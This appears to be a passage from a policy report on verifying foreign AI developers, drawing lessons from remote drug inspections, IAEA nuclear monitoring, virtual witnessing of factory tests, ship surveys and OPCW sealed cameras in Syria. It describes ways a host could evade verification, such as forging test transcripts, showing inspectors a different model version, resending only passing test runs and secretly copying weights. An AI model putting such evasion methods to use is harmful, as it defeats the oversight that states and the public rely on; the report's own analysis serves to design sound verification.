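During the pandemic, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA) reviewed its members' experience of remote inspection. A working group led by the British regulator, with members from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere, published *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches to GCP and GMP* (2021). The group found remote inspection useful for maintaining at least minimal oversight, but did not think it would fully replace on-site inspection. The European Union's medicines agency summarised the paper as supporting remote inspection as a complement to on-site inspection, though its role outside emergencies still needed to be defined (EMA, 2021).

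Interviews were one of the main weaknesses of remote inspections. Inspectors could not read body language well enough to notice when someone was nervous or evasive. Staff had more time to prepare their answers, so it was harder to tell whether they knew and followed their procedures. The camera showed only part of the room, so inspectors could not rule out that other people were present or that someone was censoring the replies.

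Physical checks were also harder. To examine a damaged ceiling or trace complicated pipework, an inspector had to give detailed instructions for directing the camera, whereas on site they could have walked over and pointed. Smells and the sound of alarms or faulty machinery did not come through reliably, if at all. Members also wondered whether they would have missed important features of a site's design if they had seen it only by video.

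The group's concern about delay applies especially well to AI. When documents or staff were slow to appear, inspectors could not be sure where the material had come from or whether someone had tampered with it. Forging a convincing paper record in a factory takes some effort, but an AI developer that has kept its software and templates could generate plausible test transcripts in the time it takes to answer an email. A verifier would therefore need either very fast access or records that the developer had committed to in advance.

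ICMRA sorted sites by what it called observational complexity, meaning how difficult it is to judge an activity by watching it from a distance. It classed sterile manufacturing, where one careless movement can contaminate a batch, as highly complex, and packaging as generally simpler. It classed the offices of importers that had contracted out all their physical work as very simple, and found them generally suitable for remote inspection.

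On this scale, the part of an AI laboratory that runs safety tests would probably count as simple, since most of the evidence is on computers. But observational complexity measures only how hard the activity is to see, not how much the host wants to mislead. When regulators decided whether to work remotely, they separately considered the company's compliance history, including whether it had previously supplied information that could have misled an inspector. The FDA's 2025 guidance also treats a record of past inspections as one factor in favour of remote tools. Regulators therefore tend to use remote methods on companies they have some reason to trust. A rival country's AI developer, which no foreign inspector has ever visited, would be a poor candidate for remote inspection by these criteria.

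After the pandemic, regulators acted in line with what they had written. GAO interviewed seven foreign regulators. Six had used live remote evaluations, and all six cut back once inspectors could travel again. Some of the seven had never made many foreign visits, however. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom base most of their decisions about foreign manufacturers on the findings of other regulators they trust, which have inspected in person.

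### Clinical trials

Drug regulators also check that companies have tested their drugs properly, which is closer to the AI problem than checking how a factory makes tablets. The standard for trials, good clinical practice, covers both the treatment of participants and the reliability of the data. During a trial, a doctor or nurse writes in the patient's medical file, staff copy the relevant facts into a trial form, the sponsor combines the forms in a database, and the results go to the regulator. An inspector traces the reported results back through these records to see whether they match the original entries.

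ICMRA's members found that they could remotely inspect trial databases, electronic forms and document systems, subject to some confidentiality limits. The medical files where trial data originate were much harder to inspect, because they were often on paper or protected by privacy law, and hospital staff would have had to scan and redact them during the pandemic. European Union regulators did not consider remote inspection feasible at the hospitals and clinics where doctors treat trial participants. ICMRA's members did not always think they could carry out full data verification and data-integrity checks remotely.

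ICMRA also listed activities that needed a witness among those that remote methods could not always cover. In clinics that give a new drug to people for the first time, inspectors check the emergency equipment, test the alarms, and watch staff give doses or take blood. In laboratories, they follow the samples to confirm that the tube under analysis came from the right person.

An AI safety test has a similar chain of records. The model's raw answers correspond to the medical file, the scores to the trial form, and the published summary to the application. A developer has fewer legitimate reasons to withhold raw answers than a trial site has to withhold medical files, because the answers are already digital and usually contain no private patient information. But the answers are harder to check independently. An inspector who doubts an entry in a medical file can look for other traces of the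 participant, such as a pharmacy record or a stored blood sample, while a model's answer may leave no trace outside the developer's own systems. The best independent check would be to run the test again on the same model, which requires the verifier to know that it is the same model.

Only a few ICMRA members had bought the software that companies use to analyse chemical measurements and examined the laboratory data themselves. ICMRA thought this could free up time for other work during a visit.

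### One regulator on site, others connected

Many regulators now combine remote and on-site work. In the simplest form of hybrid inspection, a regulator reads documents and interviews staff remotely, then makes a shorter visit to check whatever it could not verify. In a collaborative hybrid inspection, one country's regulator goes to the site while regulators from other countries join by video.

ICMRA has been running a pilot of collaborative hybrid inspections. By May 2024 the FDA had taken part in two, once as the regulator on site and once as a remote participant. The pilot was still under way in September 2025, when the FDA wrote that it would use the experience to decide what to do next. Joint inspections of ingredient manufacturers, an older form of cooperation, fell by 50% from one reporting period to the next, according to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing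 effort*.

The FDA has already adopted a related method for its own staff. Under the September 2025 guidance, a factory inspection team can bring in an expert by video if the expert cannot travel. The team must start the inspection before it connects the expert, and a team member on site must take part in each conversation. The expert reports any observations to the team, which confirms them while still at the factory and decides whether to include them in the official list of findings. If the company cannot provide a good enough connection, the team may use the FDA's equipment.

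A similar rule applies when a remote assessment comes before an inspection. Under the June 2025 guidance, investigators must confirm on site any observation from the assessment before adding it to the inspection's findings. The FDA still lets inspectors use remote evidence to decide what to examine, and it can even base a warning letter on records alone.

The agency also does not intend to record the sessions with remote experts. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA finalizes guidance on alternative inspection tools*, reports that an industry association had asked the agency not to record them, pointing out that the video could reveal trade secrets and that some countries, such as Germany, restrict the filming of employees. AI developers would probably make the same request. If the verifier agreed, its experts would have to notice any problems during the session, because they would have no footage to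 check if they became suspicious later.

A collaborative inspection could suit two countries that will not admit each other's officials. Inspectors from a third country could visit the AI laboratory while experts from the rival country watched remotely, asked questions and told the inspectors where to look next. If the rival trusted the inspectors, this would restore much of what a purely remote verifier loses.

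The FDA is careful about whose inspections it relies on. It has agreements to recognise inspections by European regulators, and in fiscal 2023 it used almost 200 of their reports on factories in their own countries in place of its own inspections. It has not sought such agreements with India or China, and officials doubt the capacity of those countries' regulators and the maturity of their rules. A report from a regulator without an agreement may be of little use. One that the FDA received was three pages long and had few details.

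Even a good inspection may cover the wrong production line. Factories in India and China are more likely than European ones to have separate lines or buildings for the European and American markets, so a European inspector may never see the line that supplies the United States. AI developers can separate their products much more cheaply. A company could give different versions of a model to different countries, and inspectors who examined one version would learn little about the others.

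During the pandemic, some regulators relied on officials already based in the country, who toured the site with a camera while inspectors abroad told them where to go. ICMRA reports that the company had to agree, that the tours served only to verify the physical premises, and that legal constraints or risk assessments ruled them out for some authorities. The method could still be useful for AI data centres, because an official from the verifier's embassy could hold the camera instead of an employee of the developer.

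### Visits without warning

Before the pandemic, the FDA generally announced its inspections of foreign factories in advance. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) explains that the agency wanted the right records and staff to be available, and that investigators had to arrange travel, visas and access to the site. Investigators also generally relied on interpreters the factory provided. GAO had questioned whether such inspections were equivalent to domestic ones.

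In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China. An inspection counts as unannounced if the factory gets 72 hours' notice or less, and some factories get less than an hour. Factories in the comparison group get at least eight weeks. The FDA planned to do about 250 inspections of each kind and compare their costs and findings, which would make this one of the few direct tests of how much surprise helps inspectors. By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

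Progress in China was slow because of pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security. The pilot also needed more staff because the FDA decided to send investigators in pairs for safety. An internal evaluation of the first phase in India found only minor problems with arriving unannounced. On two occasions another country's regulator was already there, one factory had gone out of business, and another told the investigators it was not ready for them. A second pilot, in which the FDA would bring its own interpreters to inspections in China, had not begun by May 2024.

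FDA officials had told GAO that the full comparison would take several years, but in May 2025, before it was finished, the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. According to figures published in August (FDA 2026, quoted in Lachman Consultants 2026), the unannounced share of the India office's inspections rose from 47% of 139 in fiscal 2025 to 87% of 76 so far in fiscal 2026. The China office's share rose from 19% of 192 to 61% of 114.

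The percentages make the change in India look larger than it was. They correspond to about 65 unannounced inspections in 2025 and 66 in the part of 2026 that the figures cover, so the share rose mainly because there were fewer announced inspections. In China, unannounced inspections roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. An FDA official later said the agency had carried out more unannounced inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. These figures do not show whether unannounced inspections find more violations than announced ones, which the pilot was designed to measure.

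Since the pandemic, the FDA has kept remote tools for reviewing drug applications, answering specific questions and deciding which sites to inspect, while putting more effort into inspecting foreign factories with little or no notice. This is easier for inspectors who already live in the country, because a visa application can give warning. An AI agreement that relied on surprise inspections would probably need resident inspectors too, and the FDA's vacant posts in China suggest that they would be hard to recruit.

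## Remote monitoring of nuclear facilities by the IAEA

The IAEA, the body in Vienna that checks whether countries are keeping nuclear material out of weapons, leaves its own cameras and sensors at nuclear sites, and many of them send it data around the clock. On a video tour of a drug factory, by contrast, the investigator sees only what the company's camera shows. The IAEA's system is the nearest existing model for monitoring an AI data centre from abroad, and some of the host countries have had strong reasons to mislead the agency.

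The agency's rights come from safeguards agreements. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had such agreements in force in June 2025. In most of these states, the agreement covers all nuclear material in the country, and the state must declare that material and let inspectors check the declaration. Remote monitoring therefore depends on a right of access that the verifier of a foreign AI laboratory may not have.

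### From the first visit to the data in Vienna

The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Inspectors go to each plant, compare it with the declared design, and count, weigh and measure the material. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation at characteristic energies, so a detector next to a closed container can help identify the contents. Inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis.

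Some plants handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, which leaves no fixed items to count. For these the agency draws up a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 519 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement error explains the difference. The agency does this routinely for every such plant that holds or processes more than one "significant quantity" of material. Porter's *Safeguards during COVID-19* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

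Inspectors cannot repeat these measurements every day, so they leave instruments behind. NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, cites cameras in spent fuel storage areas and seals on reactor components as examples. Spent fuel is used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium. At a storage pond, a camera might photograph the crane every few minutes while a radiation sensor by the exit registers any fuel that passes. Each instrument's housing shows marks if someone opens it.

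Seals only show whether someone has opened a container or a hatch. Inspectors used to send the agency's standard metal seals back to headquarters for examination, but they can check a newer type on the spot. Electronic seals record each opening. In large storage areas, the agency has also begun to use laser curtains, which detect anyone entering, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

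A modern camera signs and encrypts each image before it leaves the housing, so that the agency can tell whether anyone has altered it in transit. The data then go to Vienna or to a regional office. Where there is no link, the instruments store the data for an inspector to collect. According to the IAEA, remote transmission saves inspectors that job and gives early warning when an instrument is failing.

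Staff compare the images and readings with the movements the operator has declared. If the crane moved on a day with no declared transfer, they can ask the operator to explain it. Most of the footage shows no activity, and software now does part of the review. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised image-recognition software for this purpose at seven facilities in Canada.

Finally, inspectors return to check the seals and measure the stock again, and technicians return to repair or replace equipment. The agency reports that its cameras, sensors and electronic seals work more than 99.9% of the time, which it attributes to duplicate systems and preventive maintenance. Much of that maintenance requires travel to the site.

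All this equipment is meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what happens to a monitored item between two visits. Once inspectors have measured the fuel in a cask and sealed it, an intact seal and a complete camera record let them rely on the old measurement. If the record has a gap, they have to measure again, which may be slow or very difficult, especially if the cask is built to stay shut for decades.

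### Who controls the instruments

As the verifier, the IAEA chooses and installs the equipment, holds the keys that authenticate the data and analyses the data itself. The host supplies the room, the electricity and usually the network connection. The host can therefore cut off the data, but it should not be able to change them without leaving a trace. By contrast, a verifier that logged in to an AI developer's own records would read only what the developer had produced and stored.

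In practice the agency's control is less complete. National authorities supply some of the cameras for "joint-use" systems, which both they and the agency use, and have helped write software for reviewing the data. This saves money and is probably safe enough with cooperative states. If an AI developer's government offered to supply the monitoring equipment, the verifier would need to examine it thoroughly before using it.

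A determined host might also attack the system without touching a camera, by feeding a false signal into a cable or taking material out through an unwatched door. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which lists capabilities for which the agency wants outside support, includes rapid detection of breaches of unattended systems, for example by checking the integrity of the conduits that protect cables. A request for funds will naturally emphasize weaknesses, but this one shows that the agency does not consider the problem solved.

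Site visits help protect the monitoring instruments. An inspector who walks around the building can find a new door and check that the camera still points at the spent fuel pond rather than at a photograph of it.

### More monitoring, about as many visits

The number of visits by IAEA inspectors did not fall as the number of remotely monitored sites rose, which suggests that remote monitoring is not replacing inspectors. The IAEA's figures for 2018 and 2023 are below.

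| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities monitored remotely | 137 | 165 |
| Facilities and other locations under safeguards | 1,314 | 1,367 |
| In-field verifications | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Significant quantities of nuclear material | 212,814 | 235,939 |

The number of facilities monitored remotely rose by 20% in five years, but in 2023 they still made up only about one in eight of the places under safeguards. In-field verifications, which include routine inspections, checks of a plant's design and short-notice visits, rose by 4%. There were more than 3,150 in 2024, according to the IAEA. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

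The last row of the table suggests that remote monitoring may have reduced the agency's need for more inspectors. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 11% from 2018 to 2023, but the number of visits did not grow as much. However, the agency has also changed how it plans its work. When it revised its approach for 45 states, the expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. The agency credits greater use of technology and better random selection for keeping its checks effective.

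Funding also affects how fast monitoring can expand. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new technology depends heavily on voluntary contributions from member states. This funding arrangement could account for some of the preference for visits in these figures.

### Charter flights in a pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how far the agency was willing to rely on its instruments. Between March and November 2020, when borders closed and airlines stopped flying, more than 1,600 data streams from 31 states continued to reach Vienna (IAEA, 2021). In its progress report, the agency called its investment in these data streams over the previous two decades invaluable.

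The IAEA nevertheless kept sending inspectors. In those nine months it carried out 1,680 inspections, 526 design checks and 131 visits under its wider access rights, and it inspected roughly as many facilities as in 2019. It chartered aircraft for the first time, taking about 200 inspectors to ten states. Some inspectors left Vienna without knowing how they would get back. Inspectors spent a total of 1,884 days in quarantine outside Austria, equivalent to seven people in quarantine for the whole period.

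The FDA, which had no comparable instruments at foreign factories, had paused most of its inspections. The IAEA had much better remote evidence but still made a greater effort to travel, which suggests that its managers did not think the data could replace inspectors, at least where the material was most sensitive.

Part of the explanation may be legal. The agency must follow each state's safeguards agreement in setting how often and how intensively it checks, so it could not simply decide that remote data was enough. But the agreements left it some freedom. The agency writes its own annual plan for each state, and in 2020 it revised these plans to put the most urgent work first, postponed other visits and relied more on remote transmission where it could.

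The agency also could not have moved its whole programme online in 2020, even if it had wanted to. Around nine in ten of the places under safeguards had no remote monitoring, and nobody could install it without travelling there, though many of these places hold little material.

The agency relied on additional remote monitoring to maintain continuity of knowledge and limit the harm from delayed visits until someone could come. It postponed many maintenance jobs, but its staff still had to make 34 trips to install, repair or support the equipment.

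The IAEA named short-notice and unannounced inspections as its most significant difficulty of the year. An inspector who must book a charter flight and then spend two weeks in quarantine cannot arrive by surprise. The agency says such inspections strengthen deterrence, and it had to devise substitute measures for each state where it normally conducts them. A camera is a poor substitute for a random visit, which could be to any room on any day, because the host knows where the camera is and can plan around it.

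The agency's two regional offices, in Tokyo and Toronto, were less affected. Staff who already lived in Japan and Canada supported 130 inspections there. The FDA's resident inspectors in India and China also have the advantage of living where they inspect.

The IAEA reported that the effort succeeded. It completed all its most time-critical checks in the field, and the number of visits rose back above 3,000 in 2021. Nobody independently tested whether a state took advantage of the missing surprise inspections, and an undetected diversion of nuclear material would not appear in these figures. The record is therefore better evidence of what the agency thought it needed than of how much the visits detected.

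### When the link breaks

In April 2009 North Korea stopped cooperating with the IAEA and ordered its inspectors to leave. Before leaving, the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Nineteen months later, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment hall there. Satellites could still photograph the roofs, but Anna Erickson, a nuclear engineer, explains in Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* that enrichment is difficult to detect by satellite alone.

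In March 2022, the IAEA lost the data link from its instruments at Chornobyl, in Ukraine, while Russian troops held the site. The war had cut the connection, rather than a host government trying to hide something, and agency technicians restored it after the troops left. If instruments keep recording through such a break, inspectors can collect the stored data later and maintain continuity of knowledge, but that continuity may be lost if the instruments also lose power.

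Ukraine has also provided some of the best evidence in favour of remote monitoring. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its instruments had been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had trouble reaching, particularly in Ukraine. Three Ukrainian power stations have resumed sending spent fuel to a central store on the Chornobyl site, and the agency plans to monitor that store using unattended instruments that transmit data remotely. Remote monitoring works in Ukraine in large part because the Ukrainian authorities want it to.

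Iran withdrew its consent in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran ended the agency's access to these workshops. The cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the footage. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras.

The resulting gap has never closed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, the agency cannot give any information on how many centrifuges Iran has now, because it has not been in the workshops since February 2021. Inspectors who returned could count the machines Iran showed them, but without a record of how many it had made in the meantime, they couldn't tell whether any were missing.

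### Iran at the end of 2026

The break became much wider in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

Inspectors regained some access that autumn. In November 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that they had visited many of the facilities that the bombs had not hit (IAEA, 2025). The next day Iran cancelled its agreement with Grossi on how to resume inspections. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the visits stopped. Since then Iran has let inspectors visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station, most recently from 12 to 15 September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that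 monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Bushehr's working reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade.

The main concern is a stock of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. At 60% enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form as one significant quantity, so the stock amounts to roughly ten.

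The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025, according to a report by the IAEA (2025) that November. By November 2026, the agency had gone 17 months without verifying any of Iran's stock.

Satellite images have helped the IAEA ask better questions. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where some of the enriched uranium had been stored. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to visit, and Iran replied that the site had been illegally attacked.

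Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential report of 13 November. Because the first visit never took place, the agency has no instruments there to read remotely.

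Diplomacy has so far failed to restore access. After the United States and Iran reached an interim accord in June 2026, Grossi said it entitled inspectors to return, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

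Iran may be hiding uranium, or it may fear that inspectors' reports would help someone bomb what is left of its nuclear programme. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the programme, and asked for assurances of confidentiality.

### A gap in the data is not a violation

The agency has not said that Iran diverted the missing uranium. In January 2026 it told Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. When monitoring stops, the verifier can no longer reassure others, but it does not learn what happened.

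On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Much of that case began with inspectors' visits. In 2019 and 2020 they found particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared locations, according to a statement by the agency's director general, who also said Iran had tried to sanitise the sites.

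No camera could have found those particles, because the agency installs cameras only at places it knows about. To look for undeclared activity, it depends on satellite images, trade data and a stronger right of entry called complementary access. States accept this right by signing an additional protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains that complementary access gets inspectors into a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with as little as two hours' notice.

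Even with these rights, the IAEA often cannot confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. For 2024, it reported that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it could conclude this only about declared material. An AI verifier that perfectly monitored every declared data centre would likewise be unable to rule out undeclared ones.

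An AI agreement could treat an unexplained loss of monitoring data as a reason for a prompt visit, or count a long loss as a breach in itself. The negotiators would have to allow for accidental failures, since a power cut and a deliberate disconnection may look the same from abroad. They would also have to settle who may visit, because the verifier cannot easily tell the two apart without a visit.

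### Uranium and computation

Nuclear monitoring works as well as it does partly because uranium is hard to make and impossible to copy. If a kilogram leaves a store, accurate enough measurements will show the loss in the material balance. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of declared models would still balance after someone had stolen or transferred copies of every one. A one-terabyte weights file would cross a 10-gigabit network link in under 15 minutes.

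Inspectors can also identify nuclear material by its radiation. The agency has received an unattended instrument that measures the enrichment and mass of uranium-235 in a closed cylinder. If an operator relabels a cylinder of highly enriched uranium as something harmless, the reading will contradict the label. A sensor that measures chips' power use or heat might not expose a training run relabelled as scientific computing, because the two could produce similar readings.

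Chips themselves are easier to monitor, since cameras and seals could show whether anyone had moved them. They resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because inspectors who know how many there are can work out the most a host could produce. The chip-hour calculation described earlier is a kind of material balance that measures computing time instead of kilograms. It becomes unreliable if some chips are uncounted, a problem the agency also has with Iran's centrifuges.

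The larger difference appears after a gap in monitoring. Inspectors who return to a uranium store can weigh the contents again to check whether any are missing. This would not restore the whole history, and former officials told RFE/RL, in *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026), that restoring continuity of knowledge in Iran will be among the agency's toughest tasks. But the remaining uranium is at least evidence. A verifier who returned to a data centre after a week without data could confirm that every chip was in place and still know nothing about what the chips had computed. The chip-hours from that week could not be recovered, and copies of the model weights could be anywhere.

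Enrichment and other nuclear work scatter microscopic particles, like those found at Iran's undeclared sites, that survive determined cleaning. Computation may not leave comparable traces. A developer can erase the files from a training run, and the chips will work as before. Electricity bills, network records and the memories of staff might still provide some evidence, but the host controls most of these.

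The speed of AI development makes the problem harder. The IAEA bases its effort on how long a state would need to make a weapon, and it puts any route that takes two years or less in its most urgent category. Its one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium is demanding by nuclear standards, but post-training that removes a model's safety behaviour might take only a few days, so monthly checks would come too late. The verifier would need instruments that record continuously and a way to respond to interruptions within hours.

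## Virtual witnessing through live video

In virtual witnessing, a verifier watches a single event, such as a safety test, over live video. The IAEA's cameras, by contrast, record whatever passes in front of them for years at a time. Ship surveyors and buyers of industrial equipment use virtual witnessing and have written detailed rules for it.

The phrase "virtual witnessing" originally referred to written accounts. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, used it to describe Robert Boyle's reports of his air-pump experiments in the 1660s, which were so detailed that readers could picture an experiment and accept the result without seeing or repeating it. Boyle also reported failed experiments, partly to assure readers that he was not hiding inconvenient results. Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, contrast Boyle with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought such procedures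 could never give the certainty that philosophy required.

### Who controls the view

How much a video proves depends largely on who controls the camera. With recorded video, the host decides what to film, when to film it and which take to send. The verifier can replay the footage and study it closely, but a host whose test fails can repeat it until it passes and send only that take.

When the host films a test live, it cannot choose which take to show the verifier. If the test fails, the verifier sees this and can ask why. The host can still rehearse beforehand and choose the camera angle.

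The verifier learns more by telling the person with the camera where to go and what to show. The host then cannot plan the whole tour, because the verifier may ask to see the back of a machine or the screen on the next desk. The host can refuse, as drug companies could on the FDA's video tours, but the verifier at least knows what the host declined to show.

A verifier can also supply its own sealed camera, which the host's staff carry but cannot open or alter without leaving a trace. The IAEA's fixed cameras rely on the same idea. The footage is much harder to edit, but it may not be live. A verifier that sees it only afterwards cannot ask the camera operator to go back and open a cupboard.

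### Factory tests by video

Buyers of complex equipment often send someone to the factory to watch the final tests before the supplier ships it. Nuclear power companies do this for safety equipment because some faults are hard to find after delivery. In 2020 their staff could not travel. EPRI's *Remote Source Verification During a Pandemic or Similar State of Emergency* (2020), a guide from an American research institute for the power industry, explains how to watch these tests by video instead.

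The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules implied that the witness would be at the factory, so the institute asked the regulator to review the guide. Holonich (2020), in *Draft SE for EPRI Remote Source Verification Topical Report*, an email from the regulator to the institute, reported that its staff found the guide acceptable within the limits it set. The main limits are strict:

- The buyer may use video only when emergency restrictions make a visit impossible, and not to save time or money.
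- The buyer may not use this method for a general audit of the supplier.
- A camera must be able to show the activity adequately. An acceptance test or a calibration could qualify, but a weld inspection might not, because it depends on very close visual examination.
- The verifier must watch live and be able to talk to the people doing the test. Recorded video does not count.
- The verifier must be able to keep a record of what happened.

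EPRI also describes how to prepare. The buyer and supplier add pauses to the test procedure so that the verifier can ask questions or request changes before work continues. They do a trial run of the equipment and agree on a second way to communicate in case the video fails. They also make sure the item carries an identifying mark, so that the staff who receive it can confirm that the supplier shipped the one that was tested. The buyer may test it again after installation.

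That last check is difficult to copy for AI. A pump can have a serial number stamped into the metal, and the buyer eventually owns the pump. A government that watches a safety test does not receive the model's weights, and the developer can give the file any name. Testing the public version afterwards would help only partly, because developers update their models and small differences in the answers would be hard to interpret.

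A year later the institute published separate guidance on auditing suppliers remotely. Tannenbaum (2022), in *Implementation of the Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) Guidance*, explained to the regulator that a remote audit could not qualify a new supplier; the supplier must already have passed a traditional assessment. If some of the work needs an auditor on site and nobody can go, the supplier can get only a restricted approval until somebody can. These rules would exclude an AI laboratory that no foreign inspector had ever visited.

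At least one national regulator has remotely inspected a company owned by another country's government. In April 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator spent three days remotely inspecting the new Hanhikivi power station project, whose main contractor was a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. According to World Nuclear News' *Pandemic drives plant operators to employ remote checks*, the regulator said it had been able to assess how well the contractor managed the project and its quality. Rosatom's head of quality management called remote inspections invaluable, though Rosatom was the party being inspected in this case. The inspection covered management processes, which are among the easier things to examine remotely, and Rosatom needed the regulator's goodwill to build the plant.

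### Ship surveys and the equivalence standard

A classification society sets technical rules for ships and sends surveyors to check that ships meet them. The main societies apply common rules agreed through the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS's *Remote Classification Surveys* (2022) contains the rules for surveys in which the surveyor does some or all of the work without being aboard. These rules have applied since January 2023.

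Their central requirement is that a society may survey a ship remotely only if the survey gives the same level of assurance as one with a surveyor on board. The surveyor must be able to obtain all the evidence that the ordinary rules require and to check the relevant items and tests.

The rules also list what is eligible, including a change of the ship's name, a lost anchor, and minor damage to the hull or machinery. Some items from periodic surveys are eligible too, but not the additional items that a surveyor checks when a ship first enters service with the society or renews its certificate.

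In a typical remote survey, someone on board carries the camera while the surveyor controls the call and gives instructions. The surveyor starts by confirming the ship's identity over the live feed. If the connection drops, as it may in an engine room, the surveyor can accept pictures and videos that the crew took offline. The society need not keep a recording of the live video unless the surveyor thinks it necessary. A surveyor who is not satisfied can reject the result and insist on going aboard.

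Equivalence is a demanding standard as written, but the surveyor has to judge it mostly from the video, and the rules do not require anyone to survey a sample of ships both remotely and aboard and compare the findings. In practice, much of the protection comes from allowing only a narrow list of surveys to be done remotely. IACS's *Remote Surveys Information Paper* (2022) explains that its members had typically worked remotely where going aboard would reveal nothing more.

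IACS also makes shipowners responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the digital information they provide. This rule is reasonable for an owner who wants a safe ship and a valid certificate, but it would be a poor one for an AI agreement in which the host may want to mislead the verifier.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has since agreed guidance for the surveys that governments require. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the committee's approval in May 2026. DNV's *IMO III 11* (2025), a classification society's summary of the text that negotiators had finalised the previous July, gives the main limits:

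- Surveyors may not check the same items remotely two years in a row.
- The country where the ship is registered must approve each survey plan.
- Audits of how the crew manages safety on board normally need someone to be there.
- Checks of a ship's security arrangements may be remote only in exceptional circumstances, and then only for selected items.

In July 2026 an IMO sub-committee went further and agreed to mark every item in its survey guidelines Y, N or C to show whether the item is eligible for a remote survey, according to ABS's *Brief* (2026). The sub-committee has not yet written the text explaining the codes.

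Negotiators of an AI agreement could sort their checks in the same way. Watching a test or reading a procedure might be allowed remotely, while counting chips would require a visit. The ban on two remote surveys in a row would be harder to copy, because it only works if the verifier has a right to visit in the second year.

### Sealed cameras in Syria

In 2013, international inspectors accepted video in place of a visit to a site in Syria, a country they had good reason to suspect. Syria had agreed that September to destroy its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, and the United Nations sent a joint mission to check that it did. By the end of October, inspectors had inspected 21 of 23 sites. The other two were too dangerous to visit because of the civil war.

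One of the two sites was near Aleppo. On 6 November the mission announced that it had verified this site using sealed cameras, which Syrian personnel operated under the inspectors' guidance. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Further progress made by the team* (2013) reports that the mission fully authenticated the time and location of the footage and confirmed that the site had been dismantled, as Syria had declared. The building was long abandoned and had extensive battle damage.

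An OPCW spokesman, Christian Chartier, said in a news report, *Inspectors in Syria Have Only One Site* (2013), that the organisation had made the cameras tamper-proof and could tell where they were at all times. He said that nobody could have edited the footage, and that the inspectors had compared it with satellite images and other data.

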